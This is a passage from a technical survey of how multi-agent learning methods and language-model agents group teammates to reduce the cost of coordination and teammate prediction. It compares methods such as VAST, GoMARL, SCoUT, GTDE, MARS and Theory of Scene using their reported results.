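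f-MAT came close to MAT on this task. MAPPO and a partly decentralised version of MAT reached only about 75 per cent of f-MAT's reward on a 10 by 10 grid and 65 per cent on the 12 by 12 grid. Three layers generally worked best. With more, the agents' vectors became too alike to tell apart. Groups that covered a whole line reached the best reward with fewer layers than smaller groups did.

The effect of group choice is harder to judge from the other tests. For 28 traffic lights in Monaco, Fan and colleagues divided the lights at random into two or four groups and added each member's direct neighbours. f-MAT did about as well as MAT, but each group contained roughly 20 or 15 of the 28 lights, respectively, so the groups left little out. With 20 power generators in three small groups, f-MAT was among the best methods and MAT was the worst, probably because information from distant generators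 was irrelevant.

f-MAT makes messages cheaper, and it needs a working communication network while the agents act. Moving robots would also need groups that change, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work.

### Groups learned in central training

When no map supplies the groups, a central learner can look for them. Two earlier methods did this to help with credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. QMIX uses a mixing network to combine the agents' scores into a team score, but as the number of agents grows, it becomes harder for this network to give each agent a useful training signal.

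*VAST* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer of sub-teams between the agents and the mixing network. At every step of training, an assignment rule places each of N agents in one of K sub-teams. The method adds up the scores within each sub-team, and the mixing network combines these K sums instead of N scores. In the experiments, K was a quarter or a half of N. Phan and colleagues prove that, under any assignment, the team's score is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest score, provided the mixing network has this property for the sub-teams. The agents therefore don't need to know their sub-teams when they act.

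Any assignment of agents to groups is valid, so Phan and colleagues could compare four methods: random, fixed by agent number, clustered by position, and learned. The learned method is trained to favour assignments that lead to higher team returns. They tested the methods on 16 warehouse robots, an army of 80 fighting another army of 80, and 800 agents playing the number-picking game from earlier sections, with 30 training runs for each algorithm.

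The learned assignment did best in all three tests. But in the warehouse and the number game, every version of VAST clearly beat the best method without sub-teams, even the version that reshuffled sub-teams at random at every step. Much of the benefit there must come from giving the mixing network fewer inputs, regardless of which agents are in each sub-team. The assignment mattered more in the battle, where fixed sub-teams did about as well as learned ones, while random and position-based ones only matched the best method without sub-teams. With four warehouse robots, sub-teams brought no advantage.

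The learned rule used only a few of the 20 sub-teams available in the battle. It put agents far from the enemy in one sub-team and agents close to the enemy in another, and a third appeared when the armies met. Clustering by position produced groups with no obvious relation to danger.

VAST requires someone to choose K, the number of groups. *Automatic Grouping for Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces GoMARL, which removes this requirement. All agents start in one group. Each agent has weights that determine how much its score contributes to its group's score, and a penalty during training pushes these weights towards zero. At regular intervals, the method moves agents whose weights are below 70 per cent of their group's average to the next group, creating a new one if necessary, until the groups are stable. A second mixing network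 combines the group scores.

GoMARL matched a carefully tuned version of QMIX on two of six StarCraft maps and beat it on the other four. On one map, six units face 24 weaker enemies and can win only if a few of them lure most of the enemies away. GoMARL put two units in one group and four in another, and the two acted as decoys. Its mixing networks had about 53,900 parameters for this map, compared with 68,900 for QMIX, but they were no smaller than QMIX's for teams of five or fewer.

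On a map with two types of unit, GoMARL learned to group units by type and performed almost the same as a version in which a designer had fixed those groups from the start. On another map with mixed units, the learned groups did better than grouping by type.

### Resampling groups every ten steps

Agents that can send messages have to learn whom to send them to. A team of 100 has 9,900 sender-receiver pairs, so there are 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ possible message patterns at every step. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) uses groups to narrow this search during training. At each step, an agent chooses an action, decides whether to send a message, and picks one recipient, which receives the message at the next step.

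Every K = 10 steps, SCoUT compares a vector describing each agent with M learned vectors called prototypes, one for each group. It adds some random noise to the similarities and converts them into membership weights that sum to one, so an agent can belong partly to several groups. The affinity between agents i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ₉ Yᵢ₉ Yⱼ₉

where Yᵢ₉ is agent i's weight in group g. Suppose there are two groups and a robot's weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Its affinity with a teammate whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With a teammate whose weights are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.18. SCoUT adds the logarithm of the affinity to the robot's score for each possible recipient. If the scores were otherwise equal, the robot would write to the first teammate about four times as often as to the second.

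The groups also simplify the critic, which estimates one value for each of the M groups instead of one for each of the N agents. An agent's value is the average of the group values, weighted by its memberships. To judge whether a message was useful, SCoUT compares the recipient's estimated value with and without the message. After training, the groups are dropped and each agent keeps only its own policy.

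SCoUT won every test battle against a fixed opponent at all four sizes, from 20 against 20 to 100 against 100. ExpoComm, an earlier method that spreads messages through a preset pattern of contacts, won none of the smallest battles and 96 per cent of the largest. In the largest battles, SCoUT took 31 steps on average to eliminate half of the enemy, and ExpoComm took 101. About 41 per cent of SCoUT's messages in those battles went to members of the sender's own group, compared with the 10 per cent expected if groups were random.

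Vora and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately in a second game, in which pursuers have to surround evaders. The table shows the percentage of evaders caught.

| Method | 20 pursuers, 8 evaders | 40 pursuers, 16 evaders | 100 pursuers, 40 evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| SCoUT without groups | 57 | 10 | 41 |
| SCoUT without the with-and-without comparison | 72 | 18 | 58 |
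| ExpoComm | 86 | 58 | 69 |

Groups clearly matter here, but the version without them also loses the simplified critic, so the test can't separate the benefit of better-aimed messages from the benefit of easier value estimation.

### Groups that agents choose for themselves

Li, Wang and Xu's method, grouped training with decentralised execution (GTDE), comes closer to distributed grouping because each agent picks its own group from its own observations. Its way of training a critic falls between two familiar ones. A central critic uses every agent's information, which becomes too much for large teams, while an individual critic uses only one agent's information, so it cannot account for how the others affect the result.

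At each step of training, an agent runs a network on its own observation history. The output is one probability for each agent in the team, the probability that the first agent needs that agent's information. The agent then makes a separate random yes-or-no choice for each of them. An ordinary random choice would block the training signal, because a small change in the probability usually leaves the choice unchanged. GTDE therefore bases the choice on

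sigmoid( log(p / (1 − p)) + ε₁ − ε₂ )

where p is the probability and ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. For fixed random numbers, the result changes smoothly with p, so training can adjust the network that produced p.

The choices form a table A, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i has chosen agent j and 0 otherwise. Row i is agent i's group. Every agent belongs to its own group, and the method deletes a random tenth of the links, partly to imitate lost messages and partly to stop agents from choosing everyone. It then merges the histories τ of the group's members:

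τ′ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ τⱼ

If robot 1 chooses robots 2 and 7, its critic receives the sum of the three robots' histories, which is the same length as one history. Robot 7 may have chosen a completely different group. For complicated tasks, GTDE can use a weighted sum, with weights computed by attention. The critic uses the merged information to judge robot 1's actions and train its policy. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone.

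Li and colleagues give an example where grouping agents by distance instead fails. Two buttons are far apart and produce a reward only if two agents press them at the same time. The agents nearest the buttons need each other's information, even though they are far apart.

GTDE was tested on StarCraft, on a battle game between two armies of 64 agents, and on Gather, in which 495 agents compete for limited food.

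| Test | Agents | Average group size | GTDE's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 20 against 20 | 20 | 4.9 | Won 6 percentage points more games than with a central critic and 17 more than with an individual one |
| Battle | 64 | 12.0 | Won every game against agents trained with either |
| Gather | 495 | 103.9 | Earned 382 per cent more reward than with an individual critic |

The central critic needed too much graphics memory to train on Gather. In the battle, agents trained with individual critics settled into a stalemate where neither side attacked.

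The choice of groups mattered far less in Gather than in the battle. In Gather, GTDE earned 18 per cent more than a version with random groups, 10 per cent more than one with fixed groups, and 12 per cent more than one that treated the whole team as a single group. The version with random groups must therefore still have earned about four times as much as the individual critic, so most of GTDE's gain over that critic came from adding up other agents' histories, whichever agents they were. In the battle, GTDE beat the version with random groups in 92 per cent of games.

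GTDE's groups exist only in training, when agents can obtain one another's histories, so it is not distributed grouping in the strict sense. The network also has one output for each agent present at the start, and Li and colleagues point out that agents that join later can link to the existing agents but not to each other.

### Groups that form while agents act

*The Simulation Model Partitioning Problem* (2016) describes an older decentralised method, which forms groups without a coordinator. It represents each agent as a point on a plane and forms coalitions by distance. The method is simple, but straight-line distance can be misleading. For example, two firefighting robots on opposite banks of a river may be 50 metres apart but an hour's drive from each other.

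*Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses travel time to group agents. An agent considers another a possible partner only if it can reach the other's position within K steps. This distance can differ by direction, as with a one-way door. The method, IA-KRC, also increases the distance if opponents threaten the route. The adjusted distances determine who communicates with whom, and the agents form groups of one leader and several followers that share a policy.

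On StarCraft maps with mazes and dense obstacles, IA-KRC won between 4.58 and 31.56 times as often as competing methods, including ones that choose partners by straight-line distance and by line of sight. These maps were built to make such measures fail, so the advantage would probably be smaller in open terrain.

Robots can also elect a leader. In a standard procedure, every robot repeatedly tells its neighbours the lowest identity number it has heard, and the robot with the lowest number becomes the leader. That number has to reach every robot, so the number of rounds grows with the network's diameter, the number of links between its two most distant members. A line of 100 robots, each linked only to the next, has a diameter of 99, while a 10 by 10 grid has a diameter of 18.

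Agents may not need explicit groups or leaders. In *s³* (2026), agents with a shared forum learn from the team's reward when to work alone, when to post their findings and when to read others' posts. They take on complementary roles without being assigned them, and no agent has to decide which teammates form a group. This behaviour carries over to larger teams than those in training.

### Several groups of strangers

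The robots from five fire services are already grouped by service. Members of one service know each other's habits, but the services have never worked together. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2026) study this situation in *Multi-party Agent Relation Sampling for Multi-party Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Earlier work on ad hoc teamwork usually assumed that an agent's unfamiliar teammates knew one another.

MARS first models each agent as a vector, using an encoder and decoder like POAM's. A graph network then relates the vectors to one another, as in GPL. GPL links every pair of agents, whereas MARS links every pair within a group and connects different groups only through randomly chosen representatives.

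If 100 agents form ten groups of ten, each group has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 internal links, or 450 in total. Adding one link for each of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of groups makes 495 links, compared with 4,950 if every agent were linked to every other. Five groups of 20 would need 5 × 190 + 10 = 960 links, because larger groups have more internal links. For 1,000 agents in groups of ten, the total is 9,450 links instead of 499,500.

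The drawback is that a message between ordinary members of different groups may have to pass through both representatives, which takes three links instead of one. MARS's graph network also keeps a single summary vector of the whole team, which provides a shortcut but cannot hold much detail about individuals.

Zhang and colleagues tested MARS on a hunting game and four StarCraft battles like those used for POAM, but split the unfamiliar teammates into two groups. MARS did better than POAM and the other methods on four of the five tasks and learned faster on the fifth. Leaving out links made no difference with three agents, because none were redundant. Leaving out links helped in the battles with five, eight and ten units, most clearly in the two larger ones.

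Grouping saves very little computation at these sizes. Ten agents in groups of four, three and three need 15 links instead of 45. The improvement probably came from easier learning, since the network had fewer irrelevant links to learn to ignore. It is still unknown whether one random link is enough to connect two groups of 20.

### What the groups make cheaper

The methods differ in who chooses the groups, how often they change and what the groups are for.

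| Method | Who or what decides the groups | When they change | What the groups simplify | In use while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-MAT (Fan and colleagues) | Designer | Never | Messages | Yes |
| VAST (Phan and colleagues) | Rule or central learner | Every step | Value estimates | No |
| GoMARL (Zang and colleagues) | Central learner | At intervals until stable | Value estimates | No |
| SCoUT (Vora and colleagues) | Central learner | Every 10 steps | Value estimates and choice of recipients | No |
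| GTDE (Li and colleagues) | Each agent | Every step | Value estimates | No |
| IA-KRC (Cheng and colleagues) | Who can reach whom | As agents and obstacles move | Messages | Yes |
| MARS (Zhang and colleagues) | Where the agents come from | Never | Links between agent models | Yes |

Only MARS works on agent models, and it still keeps a separate vector for every teammate, so it reduces the computation needed to relate the models to one another but not the number of models. None of the papers on the seven methods tests whether a single model can replace the models of a group's members.

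A grouping that suits value estimates can be poor for prediction. In the two-button example, the two agents belong together because the reward depends on both. But a group model that described them by their average position would place them halfway between the buttons, where neither is. Prediction would work better if each were grouped with other agents that move similarly. GoMARL's decoys are a more encouraging case, because the two units in that group contributed in the same way and behaved alike.

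### The cost of choosing groups

Sorting agents into groups can itself require comparing every pair. GTDE's network gives every agent a probability for every other, which makes 495² = 245,025 probabilities per step in Gather. VAST's learned rule takes computation proportional to the number of agents for each agent at each step, so the team's total is also quadratic.

Comparing agents with a few prototypes avoids most of the pairwise comparisons. SCoUT compares 100 agents with ten prototypes, which takes 1,000 comparisons. It also computes a full table of 10,000 affinities, but only once every ten steps. Recalculating every distance at every step would take too much computation, so IA-KRC keeps a map with separate layers for things that change slowly, such as walls, things that change sometimes, such as doors, and threats that change constantly. When something changes, it recalculates distances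 only for pairs of agents within K steps of the change.

This quadratic growth in computation is less serious than it looks, because one run of GTDE's network produces all 495 of an agent's probabilities. When a robot groups its teammates by behaviour, describing them takes the most computation. If it runs an encoder on each of its 99 teammates to get their vectors, it has already done as much computation as it would by modelling each one separately.

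The robot can still save time by running the encoder on its teammates less often than it predicts them. Suppose an encoder run takes as long as a prediction, and the robot uses the two-level scheme from the previous section with 18 models. If it regroups at every step, it needs 99 + 18 = 117 runs per step, more than the 99 for separate models. If it regroups every ten steps, it needs an average of 99/10 + 18, or about 28, runs per step. It can also skip the encoder and group teammates by something it can read directly, such as their fire service or position.

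### When agents disagree about groups

If a robot uses groups only to predict its teammates, another robot can group them differently without harm. GTDE allows this in training because it doesn't require two agents to choose each other.

Disagreement about who belongs to which group does harm when robots act on their membership. Suppose 100 robots form ten crews of ten, and each crew goes to a small fire that needs ten robots. If one robot wrongly believes it belongs to another crew, only nine arrive and their fire does not shrink. Even small error rates make disagreement likely. If each of the ten members judges whether each of its nine crewmates belongs to the crew, they make 90 judgements in total. If each judgement is correct with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the probability that all 90 are correct is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent.

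Robots without a radio can avoid disagreeing about the groups by using a fact they all know. VAST's fixed assignment puts agent i in sub-team (i mod K) + 1, where K is the number of sub-teams. This needs no messages, and the robots cannot disagree if each can read the others' numbers. It worked about as well as the learned assignment in the battle with 80 agents. But a robot's number gives no information about its position or behaviour, so these groups are often unsuitable for prediction.

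Agents that can communicate can negotiate. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models negotiate in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Every agent is a copy of the same model. It exchanges messages with its neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, then announces its decision. The team succeeds only if all the decisions are compatible. The table shows the percentage of networks in which each of the two best models succeeded.

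| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All agents choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Exactly one agent is the leader | 89 | 96 |
| Agents form pairs without conflict | 75 | 55 |
| A minimal set of coordinators covers every link | 73 | 40 |
| No agent chooses the same group as a neighbour | 62 | 58 |

Agreeing on a single value or leader was much easier for the models than splitting into pairs or groups, although theory would suggest the opposite. The minimum number of rounds needed to elect a leader or agree on a value grows with the network's diameter, whereas the known lower bounds for the other three tasks hardly grow with the number of agents. The models had difficulty making many different decisions that all had to fit together. A single mistake spoils the result, and if each of 16 agents were independently right 97 per cent of the time, all of them would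 be right only about 61 per cent of the time.

These models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Grötschla and colleagues also found that success fell as networks grew. In the task most like forming groups, the last in the table, each agent had to choose a different group from its neighbours, as when a team divides up roles. Both models failed in about four networks out of ten. Robots that group with similar neighbours face a different problem, which may be easier.

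### The cost of regrouping

Groups can soon become wrong because robots move and change their behaviour. Vora and colleagues trained SCoUT with four group counts and with regrouping intervals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps. They argue that short intervals cause needless changes and long ones leave agents in outdated groups. Eight groups and a ten-step interval gave the best result in both the battle and pursuit games, but three other settings came close in the pursuit game, with intervals of 10, 15 and 20 steps. The results are stronger evidence for a moderate number of groups in the battle game than for any particular interval.

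Zang and colleagues note that GoMARL's changing groups may also make agents learn less efficiently early in training, although the groups speed up learning later. In the battle with decoys, a version that kept all six units in one group learned faster than GoMARL, but its results were much less consistent. A team with little time to learn might do better with fixed groups.

Negotiating groups also takes time, because the agents must exchange messages. Grötschla and colleagues allowed 2D + 1 rounds for electing a leader in a network of diameter D, which would be 37 rounds for 100 robots in a 10 by 10 grid. If each round takes one step and the groups are useful for only ten steps, they are out of date before the robots have chosen a leader. A crew of ten in direct contact with one another forms a network of diameter 1 and needs three rounds. Small crews can therefore reorganise quickly, but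 reorganising the whole team makes sense only if the result will last for many steps.

Regrouping also makes some of what a group model has learned useless. Suppose a robot has seen two members of a crew heading for the largest fire and now believes with probability 0.98 that the whole crew is "largest first". If the crew then swaps half its members with another, that belief describes a crew that no longer exists. The robot can guard against this by keeping a small belief about each teammate and rebuilding the group models whenever the groups change. This takes only 99 updates, each needing little computation, and the robot can still run the more demanding predictions once per group. But it then has to recognise its teammates individually, and it no longer learns anything about the others from seeing one member until it combines its beliefs about them.

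## When language models predict their teammates

Many newer agents are language models, which read a description of the situation and reply with an action. Such an agent doesn't need a separate trained network for each teammate, because it can write a prediction about any of them. But it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the time a prediction takes is proportional to its length.

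If a prediction takes 50 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens per second, predicting 99 teammates takes 4,950 tokens and about 50 seconds, ten times as long as the firefighting robot has for a decision. The robot could send 99 requests in parallel, but each would have to include the description of the fires, so the model would read it 99 times unless the software reuses that work. Responses also have a maximum length, and if the model reaches it before stating an action, the agent has no decision.

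At this speed, an agent can't simulate hundreds of futures. It usually writes one prediction for each teammate and responds to that, so there are no other predictions to average out a wrong guess.

### A stream of hypotheses for each opponent

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, described an early agent of this kind. From the record of past play, a language model writes a guess at another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses it to predict the player's next move. Each hypothesis has a value V, which the agent updates after every prediction:

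V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on the hypothesis and stops testing alternatives. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row. A single wrong one always takes it back below the threshold, because V never exceeds 1 and 1 + 0.3 × (−1 − 1) = 0.4.

The agent keeps a separate stream of hypotheses for every other player. Updating one stream takes eight requests to the language model until a hypothesis reaches the threshold, and two afterwards. Updating seven streams at once would take 56 requests if none has a hypothesis at the threshold and 14 if all do. For 99 streams, the totals would be 792 and 198.

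Cross and colleagues tested the agent against seven opponents in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players walk around, collect resources and challenge one another. It scored higher than the other language-model agents and the reinforcement learning methods in six of eight scenarios, with five games per scenario. Its best results came against populations in which everyone played the same move, where a single group model could have replaced all seven streams.

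In 2024, a two-player game of 1,000 steps cost about $10 and took 45 minutes using this method with GPT-4. ReAct, a simple method in which the model reasons about the situation and then acts, cost $6 and took 14 minutes. Llama 3, an open model, could not play the eight-player version because it could not read enough text at once.

### Seven ways to coordinate without talking

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that predict teammates with methods that don't. Every agent in the main experiments was a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. The agents acted at the same time and could not communicate. Their prompts were identical except for a line giving each agent a public role, such as "Leader", "Follower" or a number.

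Three methods predict the other agents. Classic ToM ("theory of mind") compares its earlier predictions with what the others did, predicts their next actions and picks the best reply. ProAgent infers the intention behind a teammate's actions and plans something that complements it. The third method is based on Hypothetical Minds. Yuan and colleagues reduced ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds to instructions for a single request, so their results may not apply to the more elaborate original systems.

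Among the methods that make no predictions, ReAct takes the action that looks most useful, Focal picks the option that stands out most, and CFD rejects any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention. The seventh method, Theory of Scene, is the researchers' own.

They used three tasks:

- In DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. Exactly one agent must choose a competitive target, and both must choose a cooperative one at the same step. Some games mix the two kinds.
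- In GovSim, five agents harvest from a shared pool of 100 units for up to 12 rounds. Whatever remains doubles after each round, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The agents can therefore take 10 units each indefinitely.
- In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen for 50 steps.

| Method | Predicts others? | DivvyBench, games completed | GovSim, share of rounds survived | Overcooked, dishes relative to ReAct |
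|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Scene | No | 99.6% | 85.2% | 1.67 |
| Classic ToM | Yes | 71.1% | 32.2% | 1.41 |
| Hypothetical Minds | Yes | 58.4% | 46.5% | 1.49 |
| ProAgent | Yes | 58.4% | 16.4% | 1.36 |
| ReAct | No | 64.7% | 26.5% | 1.00 |
| CFD | No | 53.3% | 59.2% | 1.16 |
| Focal | No | 46.4% | 20.2% | 1.11 |

Predicting the partner clearly helped in Overcooked, as it did for the much smaller networks in *JaxAHT*. In GovSim it often made things worse. An agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first, and the shared pool collapses.

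### A hundred agents and one answer

Yuan and colleagues then increased the number of agents sharing the pool to 100 and counted how many of the other 99 an agent named in its predictions under each method. They also counted the decisions lost because the response was too long or the software could not read it, in which case the agent made a default move.

| Method | Other agents named, on average | Decisions lost |
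|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | 92 | 48% |
| Classic ToM | 26 | 37% |
| ProAgent | 6 | 7% |

In DivvyBench teams of two to five, all three methods named every other agent. A response had to fit the agent's beliefs as well as its predictions into 8,192 tokens, or about 83 for each of 99 agents. The averages leave out responses that reached this limit. This may explain how Classic ToM lost over a third of its decisions while naming only 26 agents on average, since its longest lists would be missing from that average.

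ProAgent kept most of its decisions by naming very few agents, but those decisions were often bad. In the first round of one version of the game, over 20 per cent of the 100 agents asked for at least half of the pool under both ProAgent and Classic ToM. Naming six agents and guessing about the rest resembles the sampling methods described earlier, but without their rule for scaling the sample up.

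Listing individuals is also unnecessary here. The problem is anonymous because the pool depends only on the total harvest, so one estimate of how much the other 99 agents will take in total would be enough. The test therefore shows how much text per-teammate modelling requires more clearly than it shows a limit on what language models can predict.

### Predicting a copy of oneself

The computation needed to model many agents is not the only reason that the predictions fail. In DivvyBench, with just one teammate to predict, the three methods were right only about 30 per cent of the time on competitive targets once play was under way. Classic ToM was right 34 per cent of the time on the first step, before there was any history, so seeing the partner's past choices didn't help.

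On cooperative targets, Classic ToM predicted the partner's choice over 90 per cent of the time, and the other two predicting methods did so at least 74 per cent of the time. However, prediction is least useful on these targets. ReAct, which makes no predictions, completed 96.7 per cent of the purely cooperative games, while the three predicting methods completed between 62 and 87 per cent.

The agents fail because they are copies of one another. Suppose a red ball is the most obvious choice and a blue ball is the second. Each agent predicts that the other will take the red ball, so both go for the blue one and collide. Yuan and colleagues call this the "symmetry trap".

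Randomness offers only a partial way out. If two agents draw their choices from the same probabilities, they pick the same one of eight targets at least one time in eight. Clearing all eight in the minimum of four steps requires four choices without a collision, and the chance of that is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Prediction can work better when the agents run different models. When Yuan and colleagues paired the Qwen agent with one running Gemma-4-26B, Classic ToM completed 83.8 per cent of DivvyBench games, up from 71.1 per cent. Pairing it with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not bring a similar gain. The two-agent results may therefore understate how much prediction helps in ad hoc teamwork, where teammates come from different makers.

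### Dividing the work from the scene

Theory of Scene replaces predictions about teammates with two short readings of the situation, which the agent writes before it acts. In the first, it considers whether the agents' roles already divide the work. If they do, for example when one cook chops and the other handles the oven, the agent carries on with its own part.

If the roles don't divide the work, the agent relies on the second reading, which classifies each target as joint, exclusive or sequential. All agents must converge on the same joint target, so they take the first one in an agreed order, such as the order of the list. They divide exclusive targets according to their roles. Sequential targets depend on an earlier stage, and each agent works on its own stage. Copies of one model tend to interpret a scene the same way, so they usually arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages.

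In the firefighting example, the robots could number themselves from 1 to 100 and list the fires from largest to smallest. Robots 1 to 30 would go to the huge fire, the next 20 to the large one and the next 10 to the small one, so no robot would need to model any other. The plan would still need to send extra robots in case some misread the scene. If each robot is independently right 97 per cent of the time, sending 35 to the huge fire instead of 30 raises the chance that at least 30 arrive from about 40 per cent to over 99.9 per cent.

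Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the part that reads targets, success on mixed DivvyBench games fell from 99.3 to 18.0 per cent. Without the part that reads roles, agents survived 58.1 per cent of GovSim rounds instead of 85.2. Hiding the other agents' past actions made no significant difference, so the method would suit robots that can't see one another through smoke.

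The agents needed distinct roles. When the two agents had identical descriptions and the model's output had no randomness, they completed 0.7 per cent of competitive games. Numbering the agents raised the completion rate to 92.7 per cent, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100 per cent.

Giving Classic ToM the same two readings did not close the gap. Its success rate rose from 54.0 to 78.7 per cent on mixed games but fell from 86.7 to 68.7 per cent on cooperative games. Each agent still acted on its own predictions, which did not always agree with those of the other agents.

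### Where the shared scene stops working

In GovSim, Theory of Scene kept the pool alive as long with 20 agents as with 5 in two of the three versions of the game. With 50 agents, it kept the pool alive for more than half of the rounds in those versions, while every other method had nearly collapsed. With 100 agents, the pool can supply 50 units per round, or half a unit each, but agents can only take whole units. The pool survives only if half of the agents take one unit and the other half take nothing. The agents could use their numbers to decide who takes nothing, but they cannot decide this with a rule that gives everyone an equal share.

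The agents also failed in long games. In games of up to 120 rounds with five agents, half of the runs had ended by round 12 in one version and by round 28 in another. The agents usually divided the 50 units they could safely take, but then in a single round they divided all 100, taking 20 each and leaving nothing. If the risk were the same in every round, losing half of the runs by round 12 would mean a failure rate of about 6 per cent per round, so even a small error rate is serious when one mistake is irreversible.

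Theory of Scene also depends on agents seeing the same scene. When Yuan and colleagues showed the two agents the same DivvyBench targets in different orders, the method's success on mixed games fell to between 81 and 83 per cent, because the agents had to find another order, such as the alphabetical one. It still completed over 90 per cent of cooperative games, while no other method completed more than 20 per cent. Robots in smoke would face a harder problem, since some might not know there is a fire.

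Finally, the method shortens what an agent writes but not necessarily what it reads. The GovSim prompt includes every agent's earlier harvests, so by the last round each of 100 agents reads a prompt containing 1,100 past harvests. Leaving them out would stop this growth, and the test with hidden actions suggests that doing so would do little harm.

### Larger models, longer answers and communication

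The models in these experiments had between 9 and 35 billion parameters, which is small compared with the strongest current models. Theory of Scene completed at least 98 per cent of DivvyBench games on all four models Yuan and colleagues tested, but the order of the other methods varied by model. Hypothetical Minds ranked first among the six methods on Gemma-4-26B and fifth on GPT-OSS-20B. The differences between the three predicting methods are therefore weak evidence about which one to use.

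Larger models would probably produce fewer unreadable answers. A higher output limit would also recover some lost decisions, but if 100 agents each wrote 8,192 tokens, a single round would use about 819,000. The researchers also switched off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Turning it on might improve the predictions but would use still more tokens.

The original GovSim lets agents negotiate between rounds, but Yuan and colleagues removed this phase. This matters because agents that can talk could simply agree on a quota, although a discussion among 100 agents would itself produce a lot of text.

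Better models alone do not remove the problem. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on 1,000 simulated household tasks. A robot and a simulated human shared the work and could not send each other plans. Asking each agent to predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. When DeepSeek had no information about its partner, prediction lowered its success rate from 82.3 to 75.2 per cent and made its tasks take 42 per cent longer.

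Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents commit too early to a prediction. If one wrongly expects the other to fetch a plate, neither fetches it. Part of the loss may simply come from the limit of 250 tokens per response, since the prediction took up some of them. Letting agents see what their partner was doing worked better than asking for predictions, and reduced DeepSeek's share of unnecessary actions from 38.2 to 28.1 per cent. The study measures agent modelling directly, but only with two agents, so it doesn't show how agent modelling scales to larger groups.

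### Shorter models of teammates

One response to these failures is to keep the agent model but store it in a form shorter than text. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to summarise a partner's likely reasoning in ten vectors, which the model reads as if they were tokens. During training, the agent plays with a copy of the same model and learns to match vectors taken from the copy's actual reasoning. A vector can represent several guesses about the partner at once, while a sentence tends to commit the agent to one.

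In Overcooked, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 94.7 to 106.7. Training the model to write its summary in words raised the score only to 97.6, while an agent that could read its partner's real intentions scored 117.7. The trained agent also predicted its partner's next action 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3. Together with the household results, these measurements of agent modelling suggest that the form of a prediction and the training behind it matter a great deal.

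Sivakumaran and colleagues did not measure how their method scales with team size. If an agent kept ten vectors for each of 99 teammates, it would need 990 vectors, about a fifth of the 4,950 tokens in the earlier example. The total would still grow linearly with team size, and nested models would multiply it further. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), for instance, runs three hypothetical versions of a partner, each reasoning to a different depth, to find out which one the partner resembles.

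Grouping would reduce the number of summaries as well as their length. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) has a language model read a description of what each agent observes and work out which agents need to coordinate. The prompt grows linearly with the number of agents, which the paper describes as manageable for up to ten. For larger teams, it suggests sorting the agents into clusters before the language model reasons about them, but it doesn't measure how much this would save. The method also queries the language model only once per game to reduce computation, and querying it more often brought no proportional gain.

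Designers can do the grouping themselves. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) replaces many individual travellers in a traffic simulation with a few representative ones. This reduces the computation needed to run the whole simulation, but the agents do not group their own teammates. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) examines whether language-model agents prefer partners with personalities like their own. It is about choosing teammates rather than grouping them, and it does not measure the quality of agent models or how much computation they need.

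### Teams with a lead agent

When agents can communicate, a lead agent can split the task, hand parts to workers and combine their results. The workers then don't need to model one another. In a team of 17, the lead deals with 16 workers, whereas there would be 272 models if every agent modelled every other.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested such teams on 200 programming tasks. In each task, the team had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose code it could not read. Most experiments used three versions of GPT-5.6, from the strong and expensive Sol to the cheap Luna. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

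The benefit of adding workers depended on their job. With Sol as the lead and Luna as the workers, two planners, who explored the program before the lead wrote any code, improved the score by 3.2 per cent over a single Sol agent. Sixteen planners improved it by 7.1 per cent and came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team, at 70 per cent lower cost. Adding more than four workers to write or check code gave no further benefit. The figures for each team size come from a single run, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

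Samway and colleagues also let the agents send one another messages while they worked. In teams of Sol agents, about 84 per cent of the messages went to the lead and only 4 per cent passed between workers. Messaging did not improve the results, probably because the lead already received a report from each worker at the end.

These experiments measure the total cost of the team and do not separate out what the lead spends on predicting its workers. The same is true of other recent studies of team size:

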